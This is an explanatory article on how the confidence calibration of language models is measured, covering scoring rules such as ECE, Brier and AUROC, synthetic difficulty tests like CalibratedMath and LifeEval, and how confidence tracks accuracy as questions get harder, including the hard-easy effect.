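# How language models' confidence calibration varies with task difficulty and answer format

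## What calibration means and how it is scored

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time by assigning a probability to every token that could come next. It answers almost any question, and its wrong answers often read just like its right ones. Researchers therefore try to obtain a confidence with each answer, meaning a probability from 0 to 1 that the answer is correct. Calibration is how closely these confidences match how often the answers are right. If a calibrated model gives a confidence of 0.7 to a thousand answers, about 700 of them are correct, and its other confidences match its accuracy in the same way.

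The formal definition in common use comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a study of image and document classifiers. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1,

Pr(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p

where the vertical bar reads "given that". Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) carried the definition over to language models in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, the paper that introduced CalibratedMath, a suite of generated arithmetic questions. The definition concerns a population of answers. No single answer can confirm or refute a confidence of 0.7, and even a large test only estimates the left-hand side, since few answers share exactly the same confidence.

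Calibration does not require accuracy. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) describe a model that always has a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. A more accurate model can also be worse calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared a small image classifier from the 1990s with a 110-layer network. The large network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older classifier's confidence and accuracy nearly matched. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) plotted calibration error against accuracy for the many tasks in the BIG-Bench test collection and saw no noticeable correlation.

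Calibration has to be measured separately, and developers rarely publish the results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures.

### Four sources of confidence

Researchers have to get a confidence from a model before they can score it, and there are four common ways to do this. An example question from Lin and colleagues, "What is 952 − 55?", can illustrate all four. Suppose the model answers 897, which is correct.

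Verbalized confidence is what a model writes when asked how sure it is, such as "61%" or "Medium". Words have to be converted into numbers. Lin and colleagues divided the scale into five intervals of width 0.2, one per word, and used the midpoints, so the middle word counts as 0.5. Verbalized confidence is popular mainly because it works with any system that outputs text.

Answer probability comes from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer. The probability of the whole answer is their product:

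p(answer | question) = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(token T)

each factor being conditional on the question and the tokens before it. If the model splits 897 into three digits and gives them 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the product is 0.504. Because long answers get small products merely by being long, many researchers take the T-th root, here the cube root, which is 0.80. The same answer thus has a confidence of 50% or 80% depending on a convention. Lin and colleagues raise a deeper objection: these are probabilities of wordings. "897" and "The result is 897" make the same claim but compete for probability, so a model may be sure of the claim and still give each wording a low number.

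P(True) avoids splitting probability among different wordings of the same answer. Kadavath and colleagues show the model the question again with the proposed answer, ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and take the probability the model gives to "(A)". If the proposed answer is 897, that probability might be 0.85. Lin and colleagues use a trained version of this method, which they call "indirect logit".

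Sampling agreement measures confidence without access to the model's probabilities. An evaluator asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and uses the share of samples that give an answer as the confidence in that answer. If seven of ten samples give 897 and the other three give 887 or 907, the confidence in 897 is 0.7. With ten samples, the model has to generate ten answers instead of one, and the method can measure confidence only in steps of 0.1.

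Apart from the 61%, these numbers are made up, but the spread between them is realistic. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested five small Qwen2.5 models on factual questions and mathematics. Verbalized confidence was almost uncorrelated with sampling agreement and with a classifier trained on the models' internal states (a pooled rank correlation of 0.086, where 1 would be identical order). A calibration figure therefore describes a model together with a method of reading its confidence, and means little unless the method is named.

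### The scores

All the usual calibration scores use two numbers for each of the N answers, the confidence pᵢ and the correctness yᵢ, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy:

overconfidence = (1/N) Σ pᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ

Overconfidence can be measured by subtracting a model's accuracy from its mean confidence. A model with a mean confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.65 is overconfident by 0.15, or 15 percentage points. A negative difference means the model is underconfident. This score can hide miscalibration, because too much confidence on some answers cancels out too little on others.

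Binned calibration error removes part of that cancelling. One sorts the answers into M groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the accuracy acc(Bₘ) and the mean confidence conf(Bₘ) within each bin Bₘ, and averages the absolute gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

binned calibration error = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

A plot of accuracy against confidence, bin by bin, is a reliability diagram. Perfect calibration lies on the diagonal and overconfidence below it.

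Where to put the edges of the bins is a matter of choice. Guo and colleagues cut the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of equal width and call the result expected calibration error, or ECE. Lin and colleagues choose the edges so that each of K bins holds the same number of answers. Every weight is then 1/K, and the formula becomes

MAD = (1/K) Σ |acc(bᵢ) − conf(bᵢ)|

where MAD is short for mean absolute deviation calibration error. Unfortunately the names do not settle which version a paper used. Kadavath and colleagues report an "ECE" with ten equal-count bins, and so does *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), whereas *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses ten bins of equal width.

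The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower score is better. The 61% confidence in the correct answer, 897, scores (0.61 − 1)² = 0.152; the same confidence in a wrong answer would have scored 0.61² = 0.372. Lin and colleagues call this score MSE, for mean squared error. Unlike binned calibration error, it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability.

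AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model that gives 0.91 to every right answer and 0.90 to every wrong one has an AUROC of 1, however often it is wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration in deployment for this reason. That seems too harsh when the only decision is which tenth of the answers a person should check, since that decision needs only a ranking.

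### When the confidence never changes

The limits of these scores show most clearly for a model that gives the same confidence c to every answer. Let a be the base rate, the share of the set's questions that the model answers correctly. Each right answer costs (1 − c)² and each wrong one costs c², so

Brier score = a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c²
= a − 2ac + c²
= a(1 − a) + (a − c)²

The last line follows from adding and subtracting a². The term (a − c)² is the squared overconfidence, which is zero only when c equals the base rate. The term a(1 − a) does not depend on c and is largest, at 0.25, when the model is right half the time.

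The algebra also holds for a single question that the model has a probability *a* of getting right, which is why the Brier score is proper. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends it to confidences that vary from one sample to the next. If every stated confidence differs from *a* by at least δ, the model's expected Brier score is at least *a*(1 − *a*) + δ².

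The identity can be used to recover a model's accuracy from published scores. Lin and colleagues compared their methods with a constant baseline, the single confidence that scored best on the training questions. This baseline had a Brier score of 0.341 and a calibration error of 0.311 on questions with several correct answers, and 0.153 and 0.085 on multiplication and division. Subtracting the squared calibration error from the Brier score leaves a(1 − a), where a is accuracy, at 0.244 and 0.146. Their model, GPT-3, must therefore have answered about 58% of the multi-answer questions and 18% of the multiplication and division questions correctly, with a constant of about 0.26 in both cases. (Accuracies of 42% and 82% with a constant of about 0.74 also fit, but Lin and colleagues report that GPT-3 did far better on the multi-answer questions.) About half of the difference between the two Brier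 scores comes from a(1 − a), which depends only on accuracy.

When a model is rarely right, it can get a good Brier score by always giving a low confidence. A model that is right 2% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.02 scores 0.0196. Kadavath and colleagues found that their smallest models had low Brier scores on programming tasks simply because nearly all of the programs were wrong. Brier scores from sets with different base rates are not comparable unless they are reported with a(1 − a), where a is the fraction of answers that are correct.

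Binned calibration error has a worse problem with constant confidence, because it can give a perfect score to a model that states the same confidence on every question. Suppose a model answers 100 easy and 100 hard questions and states 60% confidence each time. It gets 90 of the easy ones and 30 of the hard ones right, so its overall accuracy is also 60%. All the answers fall in one bin, and the pooled calibration error is exactly 0. Yet the model is 30 points underconfident on the easy questions and 30 points overconfident on the hard ones. The table compares it with a model that gives the same answers but states 90% on easy questions and 30% on hard ones.

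| | 60% every time | 90% on easy, 30% on hard |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence, easy questions | −0.30 | 0 |
| Overconfidence, hard questions | +0.30 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.81 |

By the identity, a constant confidence of 60% gives a Brier score of 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 on the easy set and 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.30 on the hard set, with a mean of 0.24. Stating 90% on the easy set and 30% on the hard set removes the squared gaps, so the mean falls to 0.15. The AUROC compares each of the 120 right answers with each of the 80 wrong ones. When the model states 90% and 30%, the right answer has the higher confidence in 6,300 of the 9,600 pairs, the same confidence in 3,000 and the lower confidence in 300. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 7,800/9,600, or 0.81. With a constant confidence every pair is a tie, and the AUROC is 0.5.

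An old result from meteorology, which Ghosh and colleagues apply to language models, explains where the missing 0.09 went. If one groups the answers by stated confidence, the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within each group, so it measures calibration error. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the base rate. Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is the base rate. Both models in the table have a reliability of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.24. The model with two confidence levels also has a resolution of 0.09, because its groups are right 90% and 30% of the time and the base rate is 60%.

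Real models come close to the constant case. On the 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had all their confidence measures, verbalized confidence had a lower ECE than sampling agreement (0.037 against 0.070), but half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). After conversion to probabilities, verbalized confidence stayed near the base rate of 28%, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set it never went above 0.50. Wang and colleagues report something similar for a model trained by reinforcement learning to state its confidence. Between an easier and a harder mathematics benchmark, its accuracy fell by 39.1% and its mean confidence by 9.7%.

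Calibration therefore has to be reported for each level of difficulty. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports signed gaps for 12 models on standard and hard tasks. Success estimates based on how much effort a Llama model expected a task to take were 11.6 points too low on the standard tasks and 6.4 points too high on the hard ones. These errors would largely have cancelled in a pooled average. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect, and *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that testing for it in models requires questions that vary in difficulty.

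Splitting a test by difficulty leaves fewer answers at each level, and the added noise inflates absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 20 answers, each with a confidence of 0.5, chance alone produces an average absolute gap of about 0.09. Signed overconfidence, which is confidence minus accuracy, doesn't have this bias because its chance errors average out to zero. It is therefore safer to report for small groups, along with the group size.

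### When a model uses only a few values

The formulas for binned error and AUROC suit confidences that spread over the whole range, but verbalized confidences tend to cluster on a few values. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3-32B to label the sentences of SST-2, a standard dataset, as positive or negative and to state a confidence from 0 to 100. Over the entire dataset, it used only eight values (60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98), and it gave 95 for more than half of its answers. Larger and newer models behave similarly. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, used between 15 and 28 of the 101 available numbers, and that each model's three most frequent numbers covered at least 78% of its answers. Gemini 3.1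 Pro stated 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those.

When a model's confidences cluster on a few values, most equal-width bins are empty and one or two determine the result. The calibration error then depends on which values share a bin. Suppose that half of a model's answers have a confidence of 0.85 and are right 95% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.90 and are right 80% of the time. Each value is off by 10 points. Under the convention of Guo and colleagues, which includes a bin's upper edge, both values fall into the bin from 0.8 to 0.9. Mean confidence and accuracy in that bin are both 0.875, so the calibration error is 0. With twice as many bins, the two values fall into separate bins and the error is 0.10.

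Equal-count bins have a different problem when many answers share the same confidence. If more than half of the answers have a confidence of 0.95, at least four of ten bins contain only those answers, and which bin each one enters depends on how the software sorts ties. The accuracies of those bins differ by chance, and because the calibration error sums absolute gaps, these differences can increase it. The choice of bins can change the result considerably. For GPT-5.2 on the multiple-choice test MMLU, Dai and Wang computed an error of 0.082 with ten equal-width bins and 0.051 with ten equal-count bins, from identical answers and confidences. For a model that uses only eight confidence values, the obvious remedy is to give each value its own bin, which leaves no edges to choose.

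Training can cause the same sparseness. Lin and colleagues suspected that their trained GPT-3 would output a number such as 96% only if that exact number had appeared in its training data, and they suggested that this is why their calibration curves look jagged.

Tied scores are a problem for ranking measures. The AUROC counts each tied pair of a right and a wrong answer as half correct, even if a finer scale could have separated them. *B-CARE* (2026), a method for finding errors in the classification of political and social stances, produces a score with only seven possible values, whereas a rival score based on token probabilities took about 790 distinct values on 800 examples. Using the rival score only to break ties in B-CARE's ranking raised the AUROC to between 0.77 and 0.79.

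The effect is larger for a related measure, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which shows how accurate the remaining answers are after the least confident ones are discarded. On SST-2, a user can apply Qwen3-32B's stated confidence values to discard 23.6% of the answers and reach 97.9% accuracy, or to discard 39.7% and reach 98.7%. No threshold lies between these two points, but many evaluation programs connect them with a straight line, as if intermediate thresholds existed. Merdjanovska and colleagues replaced the line with a step and compared five methods on four datasets. Sampling agreement, with four samples per question, fell from first place (0.808) to last (0.683), while answer probability, which has hardly any ties, stayed at 0.723. Much of the inflation probably comes from the far end of the curve, where accuracy is set to 1 by convention once every answer has been discarded.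 If a method gives most answers its top confidence value, a long straight line rises to that point and increases the method's score, even though there are no thresholds along it.

Instead of using the model's stated confidence, such as "95", they propose adding the expected values of the tens and units digits, calculated from the model's token probabilities. On SST-2, this increased the number of distinct confidence values from eight to 630, and a user who wants 98% accuracy has to discard 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%. Averaged over the four datasets, AUROC rose slightly, from 0.661 to 0.670. ECE went from 0.235 to 0.234, so the finer scale helped with setting thresholds but barely improved calibration.

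## How synthetic tests set the difficulty of a question

A calibration test has to include both questions the model usually answers correctly and questions it usually gets wrong, because otherwise a model could score well by always giving the same confidence. The tester also has to know in advance which questions are easy for the model and which are hard. If the questions were instead sorted afterwards by whether the model got them right, a perfectly calibrated model that gives a confidence of 0.5 and is right half the time would seem 50 points overconfident on the "hard" half and 50 points underconfident on the "easy" half.

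Lin and colleagues consider it crucial that some questions in CalibratedMath are predictably easier or harder for GPT-3 than others. They also tried smaller models, but these did so badly at arithmetic that answering every question with 0% confidence would have been reasonably well calibrated.

A computer program can easily generate such questions by filling a template with random numbers of a chosen length and computing the right answers. Since the supply is practically unlimited, a researcher can estimate a model's accuracy on one batch of questions to predict how hard the next batch will be. With 100 questions of one kind, the standard error of the estimate is at most √(0.25/100), or 5 percentage points. A model is also less likely to have memorized the answer to a new question, at least when the numbers are long.

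A program can grade answers even when a question has more than one right answer. *ReSyn* (2026), a system for generating training problems, gives each kind of problem a verifier, code that accepts or rejects a proposed answer. For example, a verifier for "Name any prime number smaller than 100" can test the number the model gives, so the answer key doesn't have to list all 25 correct answers.

### The questions in CalibratedMath

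The 21 tasks in CalibratedMath, such as addition, rounding and finding remainders, form three groups. Lin and colleagues divide the tasks into 196 sub-tasks by the number of digits in each operand (a number the question operates on) and by number format, such as "1000" or "1,000". Digit count and format both affect GPT-3's accuracy. Addition has 24 sub-tasks, while adding three numbers, a separate task, has one.

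| Group | Tasks | Sub-tasks | Examples | GPT-3's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-subtract | 7 | 109 | What is 14 + 27? What is 10 more than 23,298? What comes next: 4, 14, 24, 34? | Median 21% |
| Multiply-divide | 8 | 71 | What is 8 × 64? What is 515 mod 8? What is 25% of 1024? | Lowest of the three |
| Multi-answer | 6 | 16 | Name any prime number smaller than 100. Name two numbers that sum to 25. | Median 65% |

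The groups are less varied than the number of sub-tasks suggests. Of the 109 sub-tasks in Add-subtract, 96 are plain addition or subtraction in one of two wordings, as in "109 − 3" and "24 less than 96". The rest are rounding, number sequences and three-number sums. In Multi-answer, 6 of the 16 sub-tasks ask for a number within a given range that is a multiple of another number.

The medians in the table are taken over sub-tasks, whose accuracies vary widely. In Add-subtract, GPT-3's accuracy on a sub-task is most often close to zero, but some sub-tasks are much easier for it and pull the mean above the median, to about 26%, the value of the constant baseline discussed earlier. GPT-3 does even worse on Multiply-divide. Lin and colleagues use these differences to test whether a model that has learned to state its confidence on Add-subtract can adjust to the other two groups.

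"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" uses arithmetic because GPT-3 is bad at it in ways that people are not. GPT-3 learned from text in which people express doubt about things they find hard. If it found the same questions hard, it could reach good calibration by copying those doubts, without any information about its own mistakes. But GPT-3 beats most people on a computer security quiz and does much worse than they do on arithmetic questions like "2 × 3 × 7 = ?".

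In a sample prompt, Lin and colleagues list GPT-3's accuracy on different kinds of question. GPT-3 was right on about 67% of questions like "What is 517 − 898?", 44% of those like "What is 7 less than 58?" and 19% of those like "What is 57368 rounded to the nearest 100?". Most people would find 517 − 898 the hardest of the three, so a model that imitated human doubt would be least confident on the kind GPT-3 answered best.

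A sub-task's accuracy is still only an average, so the suite makes difficulty much more predictable for groups of questions than for single ones. GPT-3 mostly gets two-digit multiplication wrong, but Lin and colleagues point out that 10 × 10, which belongs to that sub-task, is easy. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) notes that small changes to the operands can turn a right answer into a wrong one even when the model generates text without any randomness.

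### Skill, chance and lucky guesses

Researchers use the word "difficulty" for at least three different things, and all of them lower accuracy.

Longer operands make a question hard because the model lacks skill. The question has one right answer, and anyone who carries out the procedure without a slip will find it. Models' accuracy drops quickly as the numbers get longer and more digits have to be carried. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, prefer to call such questions tedious, since each step stays as easy as before and only the number of steps grows. If a model gets each of T steps right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects an error, then

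Pr(answer is correct) = pᵀ

If a model has a 99% chance of getting each step right, independently of the other steps, it answers correctly 90% of the time after 10 steps and 37% of the time after 100. Models that check their work can do better than this. Whether or not they check, this kind of difficulty shrinks as models improve.

Predicting the age at which someone will die is hard because the outcome depends on chance. LifeEval, a test introduced in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, uses US life tables to calculate the success rate of the best possible guess, which is the highest rate a model can achieve through skill. It measures a question's difficulty as 1 minus that rate.

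Accuracy also depends on how likely a guess is to be right. A number picked at random from 1 to 99 has a 9% chance of being a perfect square, a 25% chance of being prime and a 100% chance of being smaller than 100. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) compares questions with one, two, four and six valid answers, and reports that accuracy rises steadily with the number of valid answers across model families and sizes. GPT-3 scored 65% on Multi-answer and 21% on Add-subtract, but many more answers count as correct on Multi-answer, so the gap doesn't show that GPT-3 is better at primes than at sums.

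If a model is right 30% of the time, the calibrated confidence is 0.3 whatever the reason, but the information needed to reach that number differs between tests. Arithmetic with long operands requires information about how often the model's own calculations go wrong, LifeEval about how much lifespans vary, and Multi-answer questions about how many answers would be acceptable. A model with no information about its own errors could do well on LifeEval from life tables alone. Long operands give the most direct test of whether a model's confidence follows its own ability, although CalibratedMath combines their effect with the odds of guessing correctly in its Multi-answer questions.

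### Difficulty as a setting

More recent generators usually let researchers set the difficulty with a number. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 100 generators with adjustable complexity, from algebra to games, each with a program that checks the answers. It is meant mainly for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for correct answers. *RLVE* (2025), another set of training problems, gives every generator an integer difficulty level that starts at 0 and has no upper limit. For a sorting problem, a higher level means a longer list to sort.

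Generators differ in what the difficulty number controls. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), a study of when models should use outside tools, uses generated multiplication questions in three tiers. An easy question multiplies two or three numbers of one or two digits, and a hard one multiplies six to eight numbers of three or four digits. Because the count and length of the numbers increase together, a drop in accuracy between tiers doesn't show which of them caused it. The study's other multiplication set avoids this problem by varying only the length. Each question asks for the square of one long number, and the difficulty label is how many digits that number has.

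In a word-counting task, Malek and colleagues separately vary the length of a paragraph and the number of words whose occurrences the model has to count. When GPT-4o had to count one word in a short paragraph, at least one of its five attempts was right every time. With six words and a longer paragraph, that happened 30% of the time. They make their other tasks harder by adding cities to a travel plan or levels of nesting to a logical formula.

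*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) also sets difficulty with a number, the number of pieces, N, in each of four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves N disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 8 disks need 255. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model of early 2025, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 5 disks almost every time but failed at River Crossing with 3 pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the model had seen few River Crossing solutions in training. They therefore use N to compare difficulty only between versions of the same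 puzzle.

Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so models had lost points for failing to solve impossible puzzles. This was the main objection to the results of Shojaee and colleagues, who replied by dropping those cases and noting that accuracy had mostly collapsed from three pairs onwards.

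N can be a poor measure of difficulty even within one puzzle. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the River Crossing test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only versions that have a solution. The model reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs in a boat for three. They attribute this to the number of workable solutions, which is very small when the boat is barely large enough. On the Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, the model failed more often as the number of disks grew, and it broke down at around 8 disks even when it could give its moves a few at a time.

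The 15 levels of *ArgGYM* (2026), a generator of problems about conflicting arguments, represent "increasing structural richness rather than calibrated difficulty". It seems right to treat any synthetic test's levels this way until someone has measured how well a model performs on them.

Human judgment of a question's difficulty is also an unreliable guide to how hard models will find it. Malek and colleagues edited 97 well-known puzzles by hand to make the answers obvious. In one puzzle, there are 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colors meet, both turn into the third color. The question is whether they can all become the same color, and they can't. In the edited version there are 15 purple chameleons, so they can: each purple one meets a yellow one, and both turn maroon. The models did well on the original puzzles but poorly on the edited ones,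 often because they repeated the reasoning that fits the original.

### Hard for which model?

One way around these problems is to define difficulty by how a model performs. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) does this for 15 types of puzzle in English and Korean. It adjusts each puzzle generator until a reference model, Gemini 3 Flash, solves about 75% of the easy puzzles, 50% of the medium ones and 25% of the hard ones, within 10 percentage points. Its program also solves every puzzle and rejects any without a unique solution, which prevents the mistake Lawsen found in River Crossing.

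In 7 of the 15 types, the hard puzzles are no larger than the easy ones. The hard sudokus have the same 9 × 9 grid with fewer digits filled in. In a task about Korean words for relatives, the model has to follow a chain of four or five relations in the easy version and only two or three in the hard version, but the reference model's accuracy falls from 77% to 31%. The hard version surrounds the chain with far more irrelevant dialogue and asks about relatives whose names are easier to confuse.

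Difficulty levels defined in this way fit the reference model. The order mostly holds for other models. Among the 12 models that solved more than 3% of the puzzles overall, accuracy fell from easy to hard in 255 of 300 combinations of model and task. But the accuracies can differ widely between models. On a cipher that works with the letters inside Korean syllables, Gemini 3 Flash solved 54.7% of the puzzles and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 69.3%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 5.7%, although it solved 74.3% of the English ciphers.

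Ranking puzzles by difficulty is not enough for a calibration test, because the score compares a model's confidence with its own accuracy. A confidence of 0.5 on the medium puzzles would be about right for Gemini 3 Flash, for which Choi and colleagues set the level, but could be far too high for another model. Researchers must therefore measure each model's accuracy at each level, as Lin and colleagues did for GPT-3. This takes little effort with a puzzle generator. When Choi and colleagues generated new puzzles for eight of their 25 tasks, the reference model's accuracy stayed within the intended range in 20 of 24 cases and missed it by at most 7 points in the others.

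GSM-Hard shows the same dependence on the model with ordinary word problems. It replaces the numbers in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, with larger ones. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested five small models on both sets. Every model was less accurate on GSM-Hard, but the size of the drop varied widely. Accuracy fell from 95.8% to 81.0% for Qwen3-8B-Thinking and from 77.5% to 25.8% for Llama-3.2-3B. A small DeepSeek model scored well below Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, at 65.0%, but above it on GSM-Hard, at 32.0%.

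Ma and colleagues also measured confidence on both sets, using six methods based on token probabilities. Other researchers have measured confidence on CalibratedMath, on LifeEval and on the questions with one to six valid answers. The puzzle studies concentrate on accuracy. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested models on 21 grid puzzles at four levels and found that GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% on the easiest level to 5.7% on the hardest. They also analyzed the structure of the models' reasoning, but this analysis does not estimate the probability that an answer is correct. Malek and colleagues and Choi and colleagues also report accuracy.

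Shojaee and colleagues also recorded the number of tokens a model uses for reasoning. This number rises with N at first, then falls near the point where the model stops finding solutions. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that the fall may reflect some internal estimate of uncertainty, though they warn that a model that makes an early mistake also uses fewer tokens. Checking calibration would require converting the token count to a probability. The puzzles would suit a direct test of calibration well because N can increase one step at a time, whereas GSM8K and GSM-Hard provide only two levels of difficulty.

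## Why confidence changes less than accuracy as questions get harder

If a model is calibrated at every level of difficulty, its confidence falls as fast as its accuracy when questions get harder. In most tests of verbalized confidence, confidence falls more slowly, so the model is overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists found this hard-easy effect in people in the 1970s and have debated how much of it is real ever since. Several of the proposed explanations are purely statistical, so they would apply to language models as much as to people.

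### The effect in people, and the case against it

The standard experiment uses questions with two options, such as whether Finland or Zambia has the larger population. Participants choose an answer and state a confidence between 50%, a pure guess, and 100%. In 1977 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported that participants were overconfident on question sets where their accuracy was below about 75%, and underconfident on easier sets. One popular explanation was that people search their memory for evidence that supports the answer they have already picked. This could explain the overconfidence, but it does not easily explain the underconfidence on easier sets.

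Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu argued in 1994 that random error in people's judgments can produce overconfidence and underconfidence at once. In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (2000), Juslin, Winman and Olsson tried to measure how much of the effect such errors explain.

One cause is that the confidence scale has limits. A participant who is certain can only err downwards from 100%, and one who is guessing can only err upwards from 50%. Random errors in reported confidence therefore lower the average on easy sets of questions and raise it on hard ones.

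Confidence can also appear to change less than accuracy because researchers plot overconfidence, which is confidence minus accuracy, against accuracy itself. Chance errors in measured accuracy therefore affect both axes. Suppose four groups of people all have a true accuracy of 75% and a mean confidence of 75%. By luck, two groups score 80% on the test and two score 70%. The lucky groups now look 5 points underconfident and the unlucky ones 5 points overconfident, so the plot shows a hard-easy effect even though every group's confidence matches its true accuracy.

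Overconfidence also depends on how the questions are chosen, because people who write quizzes like surprising facts. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 sets of results from ordinary quizzes with 35 from questions drawn at random from a defined population, such as all German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Mean confidence was 73% in both. Accuracy was 64% on the ordinary quizzes and 72% on the random samples, so overconfidence shrank from 9 points to 1.

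They then corrected the hard-easy effect itself in 17 random samples from their own laboratory. Before correction, overconfidence fell by 6.3 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy, a slope of −0.63. Correcting only for the limits of the scale changed the slope to −0.41. To keep the same chance errors from affecting both measures, they also measured accuracy on one half of the data and overconfidence on the other, which by itself gave a slope of −0.42. With both corrections, the slope was −0.20 ± 0.27, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero but also compatible with an effect of −0.4. They warn that errors may accumulate when corrections are combined.

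A short derivation shows how easily the effect arises. Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, defines it as a negative covariance, across tests, between accuracy and overconfidence:

cov(accuracy, overconfidence) = cov(accuracy, confidence) − var(accuracy)

Dividing by var(accuracy) turns this into slopes. If confidence rises by b points for each point of accuracy, overconfidence changes by b − 1 points, so a hard-easy effect appears whenever b is below 1. Someone who states confidences at random has a b of 0 and shows the effect in full. So does an ideal judge whose confidence on every question equals the true chance of being right, because luck changes the score on a short test but not the judge's confidence. Merkle concludes that we can't use the effect to tell good judges from bad ones.

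Harvey (1997) objected in *Confidence in judgment* that those who call overconfidence a regression artefact seem to use "overconfidence" to mean something quite different from what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain. For language models, at least, finding a hard-easy effect means little until researchers know its size and have removed luck from the measurement of accuracy.

### LifeEval

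*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* introduces LifeEval, a test of predicting age at death. Each question gives an American's sex and the age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The difficulty depends mainly on this distance, called the radius.

The model's accuracy comes from US life tables. Let k be the guess, r the radius, a the age already reached and s the sex. The probability that the guess is close enough is

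p(k, r | a, s) = Σ Sᵢ(a, s) × qᵢ(s), summed over ages i from k − r to k + r

Here qᵢ is the probability that a person who has reached age i dies at that age, and Sᵢ, the probability that a person aged a lives to age i, is the product (1 − qₐ)(1 − qₐ₊₁)…(1 − qᵢ₋₁). For a guess of 78 and a radius of 5, the sum covers the 11 ages from 73 to 83. The sum replaces the usual 1 or 0 for a right or wrong answer, so a model can't score well or badly by luck.

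The study tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 on 808 questions. On the hardest questions, where a guess had to be within 1 year of the correct answer, the models' mean confidence was 34.2%, but their guesses had only a 9.6% chance of being close enough, so they were 24.6 points overconfident. On the easiest, where a guess could be off by up to 20 years, mean confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%, so they were 11.5 points underconfident.

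The study divides the models into five reasoning models, meaning models marketed as working through a problem before they answer, and six chat models.

| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Mean confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Binned calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Hard-easy coefficient | 0.168 | 0.732 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
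| Confidences that are multiples of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

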